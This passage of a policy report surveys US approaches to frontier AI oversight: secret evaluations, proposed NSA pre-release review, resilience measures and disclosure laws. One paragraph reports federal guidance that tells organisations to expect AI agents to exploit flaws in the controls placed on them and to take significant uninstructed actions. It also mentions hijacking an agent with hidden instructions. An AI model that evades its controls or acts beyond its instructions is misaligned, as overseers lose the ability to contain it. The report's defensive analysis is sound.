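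Test questions need to be secret so that developers can't train models on them, but it is harder to justify keeping the whole process secret. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres check the evaluations and that the government publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. AISI's own review missed its mistake with Zero Energy's router, which supports her argument for outside checks.

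In September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord. The accord relies largely on measures such as internal and external auditors, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). By November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

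The US testing institute, part of the Commerce Department, was in a weak position to do the monitoring. The government had recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press reports that it had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the White House had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference with the institute's findings, while others hoped the arrangement would bring it more money and influence.

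Some of the institute's work still became public. In October, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of roughly 30 frontier models answered about 67% correctly. The questions have both harmless and harmful uses, and the developers keep the data private so that models can't learn the answers.

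Britain's AISI was much more open about cyber capabilities. Hospitals and other governments can use its published reports on the leading models to plan, which they cannot do with a classified benchmark.

Congress had passed no general law on frontier models by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but Trump remains president. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects proposals on frontier models but warns that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

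### Approval before release

Supporters of mandatory approval argue that some harms are too large to accept and that nobody can undo a bad release, especially of an open-weight model. If a model can cross a warning level and a dangerous level in one step, they say, only a test of that particular model will catch it in time. They therefore see poor forecasts as a reason for wide safety margins and would require the developer to show that a model is safe enough.

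Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill along these lines on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

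A draft Senate bill from September would let the government block unsafe models, give AI companies a legal duty of care, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

One objection to government review is that reviewers face the same difficulties as everyone else. They may run out of time, use a poor harness or overlook an ability. Supporters can reply that reviewers don't have to predict anything, because the model already exists, and that an imperfect test is better than none. The evidence supports this reply for skills that testers already know to look for, but much less strongly for abilities that nobody has thought of.

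Review capacity is a more serious problem. If six companies each submitted a new or substantially modified model every two months, the government would have 36 reviews a year. About three would be under way at any time if each took 30 days, or six if each took 60. Gottheimer's bill lets a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline, so an understaffed agency would approve models by default. Without that rule, the same agency could delay harmless models for months.

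Approval before release also comes too late for accidents inside a company. A review just before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Delaying a release can also hurt defenders, since organisations such as Mozilla use new models to find and fix software flaws. Staged release reduces this harm by giving defenders access while the review continues, but someone still has to choose which defenders get access, and Trump's order gives no criteria.

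### Preparing for capabilities nobody foresaw

Other people see poor forecasts as a reason not to write rules about particular skills. If nobody knows which skill will appear next, such a rule will probably target the wrong one. They would rather make society less vulnerable through faster repairs, secure backups and practised responses to incidents. These measures help against any attacker, including one who uses a foreign open-weight model that no domestic regulator approved.

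Much of the executive order takes this approach. It directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, checks the findings and helps distribute fixes. It also directs the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to give operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities easier access to defensive tools.

Better discovery increases the amount of repair work. If people report $\lambda$ flaws a month and repairs take $W$ months on average, the number waiting for repair at any time is

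$$Q = \lambda W.$$

If maintainers receive 20 reports a month and take an average of two months to repair each flaw, 40 flaws will be waiting at any time. If reports rise to 3.62 times as many, the increase Epoch AI found in May at organisations in Project Glasswing, about 145 will be waiting. To bring that back to 40, maintainers would have to cut the average repair time to about 17 days. Until they do, a better search tool could also help attackers, because more people will know about unrepaired flaws.

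Incident response needs its own rules. On 16 October, CISA, the NSA and the US standards institute NIST published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls placed on them. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, strict limits on network connections, ways to stop an agent quickly, and regular drills. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that organisations should confirm they have contained a problem before agents resume work.

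The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The definition therefore excludes cases where a criminal tells a model to attack a bank or an attacker hijacks an agent with hidden instructions. The practices suit accidents like the one at Hugging Face, but defenders need other guidance for deliberate attacks.

Unpredictability is a good reason to invest in resilience, but a weak reason to do nothing about the models themselves. Resilience works best where defenders can repair the weakness. A browser maker can send out an update within days, but a hospital may depend on old equipment that nobody can update, and no software patch will protect people from a new pathogen. Preparation also depends on forecasts, since a hospital needs to know roughly how many months it has. And the premise that nobody can foresee these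 skills is too strong for cybersecurity, where researchers saw the general direction well in advance but misjudged the speed.

### Information that lets rules change

A third approach is to require companies to provide information now and tighten the rules as evidence accumulates. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. Supporters of information duties think governments can partly escape this dilemma because companies already have much of the missing knowledge.

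California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act largely take this approach. SB 53 requires developers to publish information about a frontier model when they release it and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The RAISE Act's reporting deadline is 72 hours. The federal FRONTIER Act would also require disclosure, audits and incident reports, but its sponsors disagree about its effect on state laws. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding new obligations in those areas. One sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline in November that would keep stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

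Incident reports are especially useful when capabilities are hard to foresee, because they can reveal abilities that nobody listed beforehand. But they arrive after something has gone wrong, and a rule that leaves out internal tests would miss some of the most informative cases. Reports of near-misses, which the federal practices define as events that could foreseeably have become incidents but didn't, could warn other developers before anyone gets hurt.

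The main objection to disclosure requirements is that a company can publish everything the law requires and still release a dangerous model. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, supports mandatory audits and told the Associated Press that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. An audit can show whether a company follows its own framework, but a regulator that finds the framework inadequate also needs the power to demand changes.

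Rules that can adapt may also adapt too slowly. SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend updates, but the definitions change only if the legislature acts. At the rate AISI estimated in February, models' time horizon on security tasks would grow almost sixfold between annual reviews.
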